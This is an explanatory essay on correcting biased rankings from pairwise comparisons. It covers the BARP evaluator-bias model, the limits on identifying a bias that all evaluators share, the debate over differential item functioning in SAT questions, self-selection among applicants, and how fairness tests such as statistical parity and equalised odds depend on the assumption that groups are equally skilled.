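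Whether such a correction helps or harms depends on whether its assumption is true. In one test, Xu and colleagues made elaboration unrelated to answer quality. With five inexpensive AI judges, correcting for elaboration raised the share of the best answers that reached the top five by 20 to 32 percentage points. The researchers then tried a similar correction for length on machine-written summaries that people had scored, where longer summaries tended to be better. The share of the best summaries that the ranking found fell from 52% to 43%.

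### What a constant correction leaves in place

Adding 1.1 to every score in a group cannot change the order within the group. Keeping that order is right if the panel's bias is the same for every member, but a custom such as judging people by their manner will hurt some members more than others. Suppose two people from poor families have latent skills of 1.0 and 0.8. The more skilled one has a strong regional accent and faces a bias of −1.5, while the other picked up the expected manner at university and faces a bias of −0.7. The average bias is −1.1. The panel sees their skills as −0.5 and 0.1, and the correction raises these to 0.6 and 1.2, so the less skilled person still ranks higher.

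Errors like this need not be rare. When Ahnert and colleagues state the ranking problem formally, they assume that bias depends only on a person's group. In their simulations, however, they draw a separate bias for each unprivileged person, with a standard deviation half that of skill. It follows from those settings that perceived skill puts about 15% of pairs within the unprivileged group in the wrong order. A constant correction repairs none of them. Even if it removes the average bias exactly, about 11% of pairs from different groups remain in the wrong order as well. (Chance in the panel's verdicts would add further errors.)

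The uneven bias widens the spread of the unprivileged group's perceived scores, by about 12% in this case. But a group whose latent skill varied more would show the same spread, so we can't tell from the spread what caused it or which members the panel underrates most. The "we're all equal" assumption gives us one fact about averages, which is enough to determine one unknown number. Correcting each person separately would require a separate fact about each of them.

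### A separate bias for each evaluator

So far the panel has acted as a single judge. But evaluators may differ in how they treat the groups, and a platform that records which evaluator judged which pair can use that information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a model that does this, called BARP ("bias-aware ranker from pairwise comparisons"), which Ferrara and four co-authors first published in 2024.

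The model gives each evaluator k a bias b_k towards one of the groups. Let g be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. The chance that evaluator k prefers person i to person j is

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp((t_j + b_k g_j) − (t_i + b_k g_i)))

If both people belong to the same group, b_k cancels out and only their latent skills matter. If only i belongs to the group in question, the evaluator acts as if i's skill were t_i + b_k. A positive b_k favours the group and a negative one counts against it.

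The scores and biases that fit best are those that maximise the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of all the recorded verdicts:

log L = − Σ log(1 + exp((t_j + b_k g_j) − (t_i + b_k g_i)))

The sum runs over every comparison in which evaluator k preferred i to j. BARP starts with all the scores and biases at zero. It keeps the biases fixed and adjusts the scores, raising those of people who won more often than the model predicted. Then it keeps the scores fixed and adjusts the biases, raising an evaluator's b_k if they chose the group's members more often than predicted in mixed pairs. It repeats these two steps until further changes make almost no difference, for at most 1,000 rounds.

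Ferrara and colleagues first tested BARP on simulated data, with 100 people in groups of 70 and 30. Fifty evaluators each judged 100 random pairs. As the average bias grew, the rankings from other methods became less accurate, while BARP's accuracy hardly changed. BARP also did well when evaluators' biases differed widely but averaged zero. Two rival methods designed to detect unreliable evaluators did badly in that case, because they misclassified evaluators with strong group biases as people who deliberately gave wrong answers. When the biases ranged from −5 to 5, BARP's estimates of them had a mean squared error below 0.3, so they were typically off by about half a point.

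The team then applied BARP to real judgements of age, from a dataset in which 4,091 online workers had each viewed about 60 pairs of photographs and picked the older person in each pair. Evaluators who were biased towards seeing men as older, according to BARP's estimates, more often picked the man when the woman was older. Their estimated bias was unrelated to their errors on same-sex pairs. BARP did not use the recorded ages to estimate the biases, so this is good evidence that it can identify which evaluators lean more towards one group than other evaluators do.

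The model needs a record of who judged what, and Ahnert and colleagues note that many platforms lack one. It also assumes that an evaluator's bias is the same for strong and weak members of a group. Like other methods of this kind, it needs more comparisons as the number of people, n, grows, roughly in proportion to n log n.

### What fixes the overall level of bias

The same argument applies to BARP as to the simpler model. Adding c to the latent skill of every member of the group and subtracting c from every evaluator's b_k leaves every chance of winning unchanged, and therefore the log-likelihood too. We can tell from the verdicts that one evaluator is 0.5 harsher on a group than another, but not how harsh the evaluators are on average.

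Ferrara assumes that the groups do not differ systematically in true skill. This assumption would determine the level, but nothing in the log-likelihood imposes it. With no penalty or constraint to distinguish between equally good solutions, the answer depends on where the algorithm starts and how large its steps are.

The split between skill and bias can be arbitrary, because it can depend on the number of evaluators, which has nothing to do with how skilled the groups are. Suppose a simple version of the algorithm starts every score and bias at zero and takes small steps, changing each in proportion to how fast the change improves the fit. With 50 evaluators and groups of 70 and 30, it would attribute about 30% of the gap to bias and 70% to skill. With 500 evaluators, it would attribute only about 4% to bias.

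BARP uses a different rule to set its step sizes. Its rankings stayed accurate in the simulations as average bias grew, so it must have attributed most of the gap to bias. That was correct by design, because the skills in both simulated groups came from the same distribution. An analyst who wants to attribute the gap to bias in real data would do better to require equal mean skill explicitly, so that anyone checking the work can see the assumption.

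For the photographs, BARP's estimates of the workers' biases centred near zero, which suggests no clear bias on average. Ahnert and colleagues later corrected many wrong ages in the same dataset and kept equal numbers of men and women at each age. They found that the workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age, and they put men's share of wins in the data at 62.7%. The two studies used different labels and different selections of photographs, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the results give some reason for concern that a model of this kind could miss a bias that most workers share, and detecting this one required known ages.

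Ferrara's other real dataset concerns American law students. The team took 1,000 of them and simulated comparisons using three measures in place of human evaluators: the law school admission test, undergraduate grades and first-year law grades. The student with the higher score won each comparison. BARP's estimates of bias by race were −1.53 for the test, −0.73 for undergraduate grades and −1.79 for first-year grades, while its estimates for gender were all within 0.36 of zero.

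The data support the claim that the racial gap is about 0.8 larger on the admission test than in undergraduate grades, but not the claim that undergraduate grades are biased by 0.73. The model would fit just as well if undergraduate grades had no bias and non-white students had, on average, 0.73 less of whatever the three measures have in common. Ferrara attributes the gap to unequal access to education, which can produce both life's bias and measurement bias.

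The thesis also suggests a check for groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. If their scores still differ markedly from everyone else's after the first fit, the analyst should suspect discrimination and add a separate bias for them. This is sensible advice if the analyst already accepts "we're all equal", but without that assumption the remaining difference could still be skill or bias.

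### Whether disagreement can reveal a shared bias

Evaluators who judge the same candidates differently can't all be right, but their disagreement reveals only the differences between their biases, not the biases themselves. Suppose three evaluators have biases of −1.6, −1.1 and −0.6 against a group that is as skilled as the other. They would give the same verdicts if their biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and the group's mean skill were 1.1 lower. The biases are 0.5 apart in both cases, but in the second the evaluators are fair on average, with one somewhat harsh and one somewhat generous. Adding more evaluators would add more differences without showing which case is true.

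The problem remains even when the judges come from different groups. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studies AI judges that may favour answers from their own family of models, much as a person might favour their own group. It proves that if all the judges and candidates come from two families, no one can separate the candidates' quality from the judges' favouritism using the verdicts alone. In its example, there is one judge and one candidate from each family, and each judge picks each candidate half the time. This would happen if the candidates were equally good and the judges were fair. It would also happen if the first candidate were a point better but both judges marked it down by a point, the judge from its own family because it is hard on that family and the other judge because it favours its own. An unbiased judge would choose the first candidate 50% of the time in the first case and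 73% in the second.

In Liu and colleagues' model, comparisons by a judge from a third family would separate skill from bias, because the model assumes that such a judge favours neither side. A firm might bring in an outside assessor who belongs to neither group. But this works only if the assessor is neutral, and the comparisons can't establish that. If the assessor has a bias of −0.6 towards one group and the firm treats it as zero, the firm will underestimate that group's skill by 0.6.

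An outside assessor's neutrality is especially doubtful when discrimination is systemic. If employers throughout an industry treat a relaxed manner as a sign of competence, an assessor from another firm, or one who grew up poor, may well do the same. In the extreme case, every evaluator has a bias of −1.1, and their agreement looks like good evidence that the group is less skilled.

Comparisons do reveal some biases, because the analyst can change one thing and hold the rest constant. Showing a judge the same two answers in both orders easily reveals a preference for whichever comes first. One AI judge in Liu and colleagues' data chose the first answer more than 99% of the time under this test. Xu and colleagues tested for elaboration bias in a similar way, by writing a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and having their model treat the two as equal in quality. The verdicts then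 contained information about the bias, and more of it as the number of answers grew. Without the pairing, they contained none, however many answers there were.

The closest equivalent for people is an audit in which the panel sees the same CV under two names. This measures how the panel responds to the name, but not to a candidate's manner. To vary manner as well, the firm would first have to decide that manner is not part of the skill.

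## Deciding whether to assume that groups are equally skilled

A panel's comparisons cannot show how much of a gap between two groups comes from bias, so a firm that wants to correct its ranking needs some other reason to assume the groups are equally skilled. It might have evidence that they are, or moral grounds for treating them as if they were.

### What the assumption requires

Friedler and colleagues state "we're all equal" as a condition on the construct space, where the distance between two people correctly reflects how much they differ in the quality that matters. For every pair of groups i and j, they require

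W(i, j) < ε

where ε is a small positive number and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions:

W(i, j) = the minimum, over all plans ν, of ∫ d(y, y′) dν(y, y′)

Here d is the distance between two people, and ν is a plan for turning one distribution into the other. Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, picture each distribution as a mound of sand. A plan specifies how much sand to move from each spot to every other spot. Moving a load takes work equal to its amount times the distance it travels, and W is the least total work needed to reshape one mound into the other.

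When skill is a single number, ranking each group from weakest to strongest and pairing people of the same rank minimizes the average gap within pairs. W is that average gap. For example, a group with skills of 40, 50 and 60 and a group with skills of 30, 50 and 70 both average 50, but the gaps are 10, 0 and 10, so W is about 6.7. The assumption therefore requires the whole distributions to match, not only their averages.

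The difference matters most to a firm that wants only the most skilled people. Suppose skill is normally distributed in two groups with the same average, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1.2 in the other. W is only 0.16, yet 4.8% of the more varied group score more than 2 above the average in skill, compared with 2.3% of the other. A correction that equalised only the averages would not remove this difference.

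Even a small difference in averages has a visible effect at the top of the distribution. If two groups have a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.1 apart, W is 0.1, but the stronger group has about a quarter more members above 2. Friedler and colleagues' version of the axiom requires only that some ε exist, which is true of almost any groups if ε is large enough. Anyone who adopts the assumption therefore has to choose a value for ε and explain why smaller differences would not matter for the decision.

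### Equal in fact, or treated as equal

The assumption can be read as a factual claim that the groups are equally skilled. It can also be read as a moral claim that decision-makers should treat them as equally skilled, because any difference in skill comes from things outside people's control.

Suppose a college finds, with a test that everybody accepts, that applicants from poor families know less algebra. That refutes the factual reading for algebra, but not the moral reading, which allows that the groups may differ. Evidence about causes has some bearing on the moral reading, since a study might show whether the poorer applicants' schools offered advanced algebra. But if the schools did offer it and fewer poor students took it, the college would still have to decide whether to hold a fifteen-year-old responsible for that choice, which no measurement can settle.

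Evidence of past disadvantage can strengthen one of the two readings and weaken the other. If one group had worse schools and fewer internships, its members have a better claim to an allowance, but they are also less likely to have the same skills today. Unequal schooling supports the assumption of equal present ability only if it affected people's credentials and not what they can do.

The choice of reading also affects what a firm can honestly say about its correction. A firm that adds 1.1 to every score in a group is claiming, under the factual reading, that its panel underrates the group by 1.1. Under the moral reading, the firm is making an allowance and need not claim that the panel is at fault.

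Roemer asks when in life society should stop levelling the playing field, and Friedler and colleagues use his question to suggest when each assumption fits. They propose assuming "we're all equal" for decisions made before that point, and say that "what you see is what you get" may be right for later decisions. A university choosing among eighteen-year-olds might be deciding before that point, and a firm promoting people who have had ten years of the same training might be deciding after it.

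However, timing can settle only the moral reading. People may become responsible for their skills at a certain age, but others can still misjudge those skills, as when a panel underrates a forty-five-year-old because of an accent. The firm would then be wrong to trust the panel's scores, even though it would be right to hold its staff responsible for their skills.

### Blind judging and objective measures

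A firm that treats the assumption as a factual claim can look for evidence outside the panel's ordinary verdicts. It could have half the panel judge candidates' files with names and photographs and the other half judge the same files without them. If the gap between the groups is 1.1 with names and photographs and 0.8 without, then 0.3 of the 1.1 depends on knowing each candidate's group.

The other 0.8 may still come from skill, bias or both, because hiding a name does not change a reference that undersells the candidate. Judges in the blind half may also guess a candidate's group from a school or a sports club, in which case the comparison understates the effect of names. Blinding can even widen a gap, because a judge who knows that referees undersell one group can allow for it only by knowing which candidates belong to that group.

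An objective measure of the skill itself would be better, like the recorded ages for the photographs in the previous section. Such a measure can also provide evidence that the groups are not equally skilled. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of physical strength, where a model forced to make the same predictions for men and women could become too inaccurate to be useful.

Few jobs have a measure as good as a birth date or a strength test. A firm might use sales figures, but these depend on who got the lucrative territories and which salespeople the customers would talk to. Such numbers are objective in that two clerks would record the same figure, but they can still contain the bias the firm hoped to avoid.

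### Later performance

If students do better at college than their entrance test predicted, the test may have underrated them, but chance in the scores complicates this check. Suppose 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects skill and the rest is luck, and that group B scores one point lower than group A on average, on a scale where skill has a standard deviation of 1. Now compare members of A and B who have the same score:

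- If the test is fair and B really is one point less skilled, the B students will turn out 0.2 less skilled than the A students. A high score from a weaker group owes slightly more to luck.
- If the groups are equally skilled and the test takes a point off everyone in B, the B students will turn out 0.8 more skilled.

The usual finding about the SAT is more consistent with a fair test than with one biased against Black students. In *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, Dorans (2010) says SAT scores are well established to overpredict Black students' college performance, and reports that high school grades overpredict it even more. Dorans worked for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT for its owner, the College Board, but both findings come from other researchers' reviews and studies.

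This counts against the view that the groups arrive equally prepared and the test alone makes them look different. It doesn't show whether they were born with equal potential, because they take the test after twelve years of unequal schooling. Binns's point about discrimination at the college also weakens this evidence. Suppose the groups are equally skilled, the test lowers every B student's score by a point, and conditions at college lower their grades by a point too. The B students' grades will be 0.2 below those of A students with the same test scores, exactly as they would be if the test were fair and the difference in skill were real.

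The records can also be poor measures. Yeom and Tschantz point out that courts record whether a released defendant is arrested again, not whether the person commits another crime. They also point to evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same offence. A university that counts graduation within six years as success will miss people who take seven, who may be more common in some groups than in others.

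The UC Standardized Testing Task Force (2020), which advised the University of California (UC) on admissions, found that test scores predicted results in every demographic group, and explained more of the variation among disadvantaged students than among others. This shows that the scores carry information within each group, but they could still misplace the groups relative to each other. For example, a test that took 50 points off every poor student would rank poor students against one another just as well as before. The task force also found that applicants from less advantaged groups were more likely to be admitted at any given score. Admitted students with the same score may therefore differ in whatever else the admissions staff considered, which makes their later grades harder to compare.

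### The dispute over SAT questions

Test developers also look for bias inside a test by checking whether particular questions are harder for one group. They compare how Black and white students with the same total score do on a single question. If 70% of the white students at some score answer correctly and 60% of the Black students do, the question is harder for Black students than for white students with the same total. To get an index of differential item functioning, or DIF, test developers average these differences over all the scores, giving more weight to scores that more Black students get.

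In 2003 Roy Freedle of ETS used a version of this method to argue that the SAT was biased. As the news site Inside Higher Ed explains, he found that among Black and white students with matching proficiency, some easier verbal questions favoured white students and some of the hardest favoured Black students. He theorised that easy questions draw on everyday expressions from white culture, which white students absorb without studying, while everyone has to learn the hard words. He proposed giving Black test-takers a second score from the harder half of the test.

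Freedle's colleagues objected to both his arithmetic and his remedy. According to Dorans, Freedle divided the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted a question, rather than the number who took the test. If 40 students in 100 answer a late question correctly and 50 leave it blank, the success rate is 40%, but Freedle's method makes it 80%. Dorans found that the benefit of the second score shrank greatly once he corrected this. Dorans and Zeller (2004), in *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, also ran their own DIF analyses, which did not agree with Freedle's.

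Dorans adds that very hard tests narrow gaps for reasons unrelated to fairness. If a school set the high-jump bar at eight feet, its trained jumpers would do no better than anyone else, because nobody would clear it. Equal results on a very hard test are therefore poor evidence of equal skill.

*Unfair Treatment?* (Santelices and Wilson, 2010) repeated Freedle's analysis with newer data and addressed some of the criticisms. It confirmed that verbal questions worked differently for Black and white students. Inside Higher Ed reports that the study found no such effect for Latino students or in mathematics.

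Dorans replied that their samples were too small, with about 700 Black students for a 1994 test and 900 for a 1999 one. The same 1999 questions gave a correlation between DIF and difficulty of 0.41 in one of their samples and 0.14 in another (ignoring minus signs). In national data, with more than 28,000 Black students for each test, the correlation was 0.18 for 1999 and 0.02 for 1994. On the 1999 test, no question had an average difference between matched groups of more than 9 percentage points. Ten questions with a 10-point difference, all against the same group, would lower a student's raw score by one mark on average.

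Dorans does not deny that DIF tends to go with difficulty, but the cause of that link was an open question. Kulick and Hu (1989), in *Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty*, had already found the link across nine administrations of the SAT when comparing Hispanic and Asian American students, as well as Black students, with white students.

More recent simulations suggest that the link can arise without biased questions. Bolt and Liao (2025) simulated tests of 40 questions in *Supplement to Bolt Liao*, an appendix to their 2021 paper on the subject. Even when no question was biased, the correlation averaged 0.47 if the groups differed widely in average proficiency and the chance of a correct answer rose with proficiency along a lopsided curve, as it can when stronger students also guess better. Without either condition, the correlation was close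 to zero. The pattern Freedle noticed is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The test as a whole may still be unfair. Suppose every question is harder for Black students by the same amount. Their total scores fall too, so analysts match them with less skilled white students, and no single question stands out. Verstralen (2010), in *A different view on DIF*, explains that analysts can define this kind of bias only by comparing questions with one another. The method can therefore find a question that is more biased than the rest but not a bias that all the questions share, just as comparing a panel's members can't reveal a bias they all share. In the simulations, a penalty on every question would likewise look like lower "proficiency".

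A question can also look unusually hard for one group for reasons other than its content. *Factors Affecting Differential Item Functioning for Black Examinees* reports that Black students seemed to need more time on the verbal sections than white students with comparable scores. After a correction for time pressure, fewer analogy questions looked harder for Black students. Whether the time limit is unfair depends on whether speed is part of the skill being tested. Burton and Burton give the example of science questions that require some mathematics. These can be unusually hard for women and some minority students, who on average take fewer advanced mathematics courses. Test developers avoid such questions where they can but keep them when the science requires the mathematics.

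Friedler and colleagues cite Santelices and Wilson's finding as their example of structural bias. It now looks like a poor example, because the bias in individual questions seems to be small, and a bias across the whole test, if there is one, would not show up in this kind of analysis.

The UC task force recommended getting students' answers to each question so that the university could try to reach "a definitive answer" about bias. Such data could show whether some questions are more biased against a group than others, but not whether the whole test is biased. UC's governing board dropped the SAT from admissions later in 2020. Zinshteyn (2026), in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions*, reports that professors who find students unprepared want the test back. The university will review the matter by June 2027, according to LAist's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is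 coming* (2026).

### Equal populations, unequal applicants

Self-selection can bias a correction, and the size of the bias depends on who doesn't apply. Suppose skill is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Members of group A apply for a job if their skill is above 0. Members of group B have heard that people like them rarely get the job, so they apply only if their skill is above 0.5. Half of group A and about 31% of group B apply.

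The mean of a standard normal distribution above a cut-off c is φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)), where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the share of people below c. This gives a mean skill of about 0.80 for A's applicants and 1.14 for B's. A fair panel would therefore score B's applicants 0.34 higher on average. An analyst who assumed that the two groups of applicants were equally skilled would interpret this gap as bias in B's favour and subtract 0.34 from the score of each of B's applicants.

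A biased panel makes the error harder to notice. If the panel underrates everyone in B by 1.1, B's applicants will have a mean perceived skill of 0.04, and the gap between the groups will be 0.76. The correction adds 0.76 to their scores, which helps them but still leaves them 0.34 below their latent skill, and the equalised averages don't show this shortfall.

The error can also go the other way. If a recruitment drive persuades everyone in B with a skill above −0.5 to apply, the mean for B's applicants falls to 0.51, and assuming equality overestimates their average skill by about 0.29. In both cases the populations are exactly equal, and the error comes from assuming that the applicants are too.

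Students from underrepresented groups made up about 59% of California's high school graduates but only 37% of the Californians UC admitted as first-year students in 2019. The task force traced roughly three quarters of this kind of gap to factors before admission, including lower graduation rates, missing course requirements and fewer applications. It could not say how many students had not applied because of low test scores. Gándara, a member of the task force, writes in *Why the University of California Should Not Reinstate the SAT/ACT for Admissions* that disadvantaged students are less likely to apply when a test is required, and that more of them applied once UC dropped it.

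That looks like group B's discouragement, but the example assumes that weaker candidates stay away. The task force found that disadvantaged applicants had significantly lower high school grades than other applicants. This does not suggest an unusually strong pool, though grades may be biased too. We can't infer from discouragement alone whether the pool is stronger or weaker. A firm would have to find out who considered applying and did not, perhaps by asking people who started an application and never finished it.

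### Whether the alternative is more neutral

Critics of "we're all equal" object that it is often false and that nobody can test it. Yeom and Tschantz think that neither it nor "what you see is what you get" is likely to be true in practice, and they propose assumptions between the two. They add that latent skill usually can't be observed. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that if the groups do differ in skill, equalised decisions harm members of the more skilled group by giving them worse results than less skilled members of the other group.

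Defenders can reply that a firm that leaves its ranking unchanged also makes an assumption, namely that the bias is zero. The panel's comparisons support zero no better than −1.1. Friedler and colleagues find similar assumptions in most of the work they review. For instance, some researchers call an algorithm fair if its decision stays the same when only a person's recorded group changes. That test assumes the rest of the record is correct, including any credentials that came from earlier discrimination.

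The reply is right about neutrality, so doing nothing can't be excused as the cautious choice, but this doesn't make equality any more likely to be true. If two assumptions are equally hard to test from the rankings, people have to choose between them using what they know about the groups from other sources. Equality is the obvious starting point for randomly formed groups, or for groups that differ only in a trait unrelated to the work. It is a poor assumption about present skill when one group has had years of training that the other was refused. A firm that still wants to close the gap in that case needs the moral reading of the assumption.

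Before assuming equality, the person making or checking a correction should be able to answer these questions:

- What is the skill, and at what point in people's lives should the decision measure it?
- Is the claim that the groups are equal, or that the decision should treat them as equal whether or not they are?
- Does it cover the whole population, everyone eligible, or only those who applied?
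- How close do the distributions have to be, and does the decision depend on the averages or on a few people at the top?
- What evidence is there besides the panel's own verdicts, and could the same disadvantage have affected that evidence too?
- If the assumption is wrong, who loses a place, and who loses one if the ranking stays as it is?

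## Choosing a fairness test that fits the assumption

After deciding whether to assume equal skill, a firm still needs a way to check its decisions. The two best-known tests, statistical parity and equalised odds, can give different results for the same decisions because only equalised odds uses recorded outcomes, and it relies on them being accurate.

### Two tests that can disagree

Let D = 1 for people the firm selects, and let Y = 1 for people whose records show that they succeeded. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates in groups A and B:

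P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in 2016, requires two equalities:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

The first compares true positive rates, the shares of recorded successes that the firm selects. The second compares false positive rates, the shares of recorded failures that it selects.

Suppose a firm tests two screening rules on the files of 200 former trainees. According to the files, 60 of the 100 trainees in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B succeeded. Each rule selects 90 people.

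| Rule | Group | Recorded successes selected | Recorded failures selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 52 of 100 |
| First | B | 32 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 38 of 100 |
| Second | A | 42 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 45 of 100 |
| Second | B | 36 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 45 of 100 |

The first rule satisfies equalised odds, since it selects 80% of the recorded successes and 10% of the recorded failures in both groups, but it fails statistical parity by 14 percentage points. The second rule satisfies parity but fails equalised odds, because it selects 70% of A's recorded successes and 90% of B's. With these files, a rule could pass both tests only by selecting successes and failures at the same rate, which would make it useless.

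The tests also need different data. To check parity, the firm only has to count whom it selected from each group. To check equalised odds, it needs to know how everyone turned out, including the people it would have rejected. It has these outcomes for former trainees but not for new applicants. If it used its panel's verdicts instead, a rule that copied a biased panel exactly would pass the equalised odds test.

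### What treating groups alike guarantees

Friedler and colleagues give a reason to choose parity when groups are equal. They call a decision process non-discriminatory if the step from construct to decision has little group skew, which is the ratio of distortion between groups to distortion within them. Their theorem is about what they call group fairness mechanisms, procedures that give every group nearly the same distribution of decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, this means nearly equal selection rates.

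Suppose the groups are within a distance ε of each other in skill, and the procedure puts them within ε′ of each other in decisions. The theorem says that

group skew ≤ max(ε, ε′) / δ

Here δ is the size of a small random shift that Friedler and colleagues apply to everyone's position, so that the distortion within groups is never zero. The distance between two groups starts between 0 and ε and ends between 0 and ε′, so it can't change by more than the larger of the two. The distortion within groups is at least δ, so the skew is at most the larger of ε and ε′ divided by δ. If ε is 0.02, ε′ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the skew is at most 0.4. Making the decisions more equal would reduce ε′ but wouldn't lower this bound, because ε is larger.

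The theorem assumes nothing about how the evidence distorts skill, so a firm can rely on it without knowing whether its panel, referees or entrance test is at fault. But its guarantee applies to groups, not individuals. It would still hold if a firm chose A's members on merit and B's by lot, as long as the rates matched. Friedler and colleagues discuss a related trick from earlier work, in which an employer interviews under-qualified minority candidates to make its invitations look fair and then hires only white applicants. They would judge the employer by its final hires, which would expose this trick but would not show that a firm had chosen B's members by lot.

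If the groups differ in skill, the same procedure becomes discriminatory by the same definition. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from A and 40 of 100 from B can do the job, but a biased test makes the numbers look like 70 and 30. A firm that selects 50 from each group has to reject at least 10 capable people from A and accept at least 10 from B who can't do the job. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge this harm to the more skilled group, which arises even though the test was biased in that group's favour. If the firm instead trusted the test and selected 70 and 30, it would accept at least 10 people from A who can't do the job and reject at least 10 capable people from B.

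### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz use a simpler standard, which makes it easier to compare tests. A rule amplifies disparity if the gap between the groups' decisions is larger than the gap in the construct. Let C = 1 for people who really have the skill. For yes-or-no decisions, a rule amplifies disparity if

|P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B)| > |P(C = 1 | A) − P(C = 1 | B)|

When there are more than two possible outcomes, Yeom and Tschantz replace each side with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes. A firm can't check this inequality directly because it involves C. They use it to match tests to assumptions. They say an assumption supports a test if every rule that passes the test avoids amplification and every perfectly accurate rule passes the test.

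Under "we're all equal", statistical parity meets both conditions. A rule that selects equal shares of each group can't amplify a disparity, and a perfectly accurate rule selects equal shares of equally skilled groups. If the groups differ in skill, parity still prevents amplification, but a perfectly accurate rule fails the test.

Equalised odds meets both conditions under "what you see is what you get". For a rule that passes it,

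selection gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in recorded success

For the first rule in the table, the selection gap is (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.20, or 0.14. The difference between the two rates can't exceed 1, so the selection gap can't exceed the gap in the records, which is also the gap in skill if the records are accurate. A perfectly accurate rule passes because it selects all the successes and none of the failures in both groups.

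Now suppose the files are wrong and the two groups of trainees were equally skilled. The first rule still satisfies equalised odds, but its whole 14-point gap is amplification. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of misleading records, in which a widely used American health care algorithm used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Checking such an algorithm's error rates against recorded costs would not reveal the problem.

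Test developers often prefer calibration, which requires that a score of 0.7, for example, means a 70% chance of success in every group. Yeom and Tschantz show that a cut-off can turn a small difference in calibrated scores into a large gap in selection rates. Suppose half of each group will succeed. Giving everyone in B a score of 0.50 is calibrated. In A, suppose the scoring system identifies 2% of people who will certainly fail and scores them 0, then gives everyone else 0.51. Those scores are also calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.505 selects 98% of A and nobody from B. A related test, predictive parity, requires that selected people succeed at the same rate in both groups, and that rejected people do too. It also allows almost any gap in selection rates.

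A rule can avoid amplification and still be unfair. In another of their examples, half of each group has the skill, and a rule classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly. The rule selects half of each group, so it satisfies statistical parity and avoids amplification, but in the second group it selects only people who lack the skill. A firm that uses parity should therefore also check how well its rule identifies skill within each group.

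### Whether group fairness requires equal groups

Ahnert and colleagues, citing Friedler and colleagues, call "we're all equal" "a necessary assumption for notions of group fairness". So before applying their fairness measures, they balanced the ages of the men and women in their photographs, which reduced the set from 6,123 images to 4,806.

The precaution was sensible for measures based on the assumption that both groups will do equally well, but the general claim is too strong. Friedler and colleagues' theorem shows that equality is sufficient for their guarantee, and their example of unequal groups shows how the guarantee can fail without it. Both results concern procedures that equalise decisions. Equalised odds is also a group fairness test, since it compares error rates across groups, but it allows groups to differ in skill and relies on the rival assumption that the records are accurate.

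Even for statistical parity, calling the equality assumption "necessary" is too strong. By Yeom and Tschantz's standard, parity prevents amplification whether or not the groups are equal, though it reduces accuracy if they aren't. An employer might also want equal selection rates for moral reasons that don't depend on equal skill. One of Ahnert and colleagues' own measures, which compares how accurately a ranking places each group's members, also makes sense for unequal groups if the correct order is known.

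Researchers agree less about which test suits accurate records. Friedler and colleagues recommend individual fairness, Binns recommends calibration, and Yeom and Tschantz recommend equalised odds. Researchers also define terms differently. Favier and colleagues use "We're All Equal" to mean that two people with the same attributes have the same chance of success whatever their group. Groups can satisfy that condition and still differ in skill, so readers have to check which assumption the phrase stands for in each paper.

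### The cost of a wrong assumption

Yeom and Tschantz also calculate how much accuracy parity can cost. They measure accuracy separately in each group and take the average, so that a large group does not count for more than a small one. If a rule satisfies statistical parity, its average accuracy is at most

1 − ½ × (gap in the construct)

If 60% of A and 40% of B are truly qualified, the limit on average accuracy is 1 − ½ × 0.20, or 90%. A firm that selects 50% of each group must wrongly reject 10% of A and wrongly accept 10% of B, even if it identifies skill perfectly. Selecting 60% of each group would avoid mistakes in A but wrongly accept 20% of B, while selecting 40% would wrongly reject 20% of A but avoid mistakes in B. All three policies have an average accuracy of 90%, so the choice between them determines who bears the mistakes.

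Wrongly trusting the records can reduce accuracy just as much. Suppose that half of each group is qualified, but the firm follows records that show 60% of A and 40% of B as qualified. It then wrongly accepts at least 10% of A and wrongly rejects at least 10% of B, so its accuracy is again at most 90%, but this time the mistakes favour A.

These limits apply to a firm that can identify skill perfectly within each group. A real panel makes many other mistakes, so parity might reduce its accuracy by less than 10 points, or might improve it if the panel is biased. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate the best accuracy a rule can reach under a fairness constraint, using estimated probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes. However, Favier and colleagues point out that measuring such a trade-off on biased data gives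 a biased answer.

### Assuming that part of the gap is real

The intermediate assumptions that Yeom and Tschantz propose differ only in how much of the recorded gap they treat as real. Under the α-hybrid assumption, a share α of it reflects a real difference in the construct:

gap in the construct = α × gap in the records

The matching test allows a selection gap of up to α times the recorded gap. If α is 0, the test is statistical parity. If α is 1, it allows the whole recorded gap, and any rule that satisfies equalised odds passes. But a rule can also pass if it makes very different mistakes in the two groups, which violates equalised odds.

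Suppose the recorded gap is 0.30 and α is 0.5. The true gap is then 0.15, and the test allows a selection gap of up to 0.15. A firm that forces the selection gap to zero can reach an average accuracy of at most 1 − ½ × 0.15, or 92.5%. If it instead allows a selection gap of 0.30, it may amplify the true gap.

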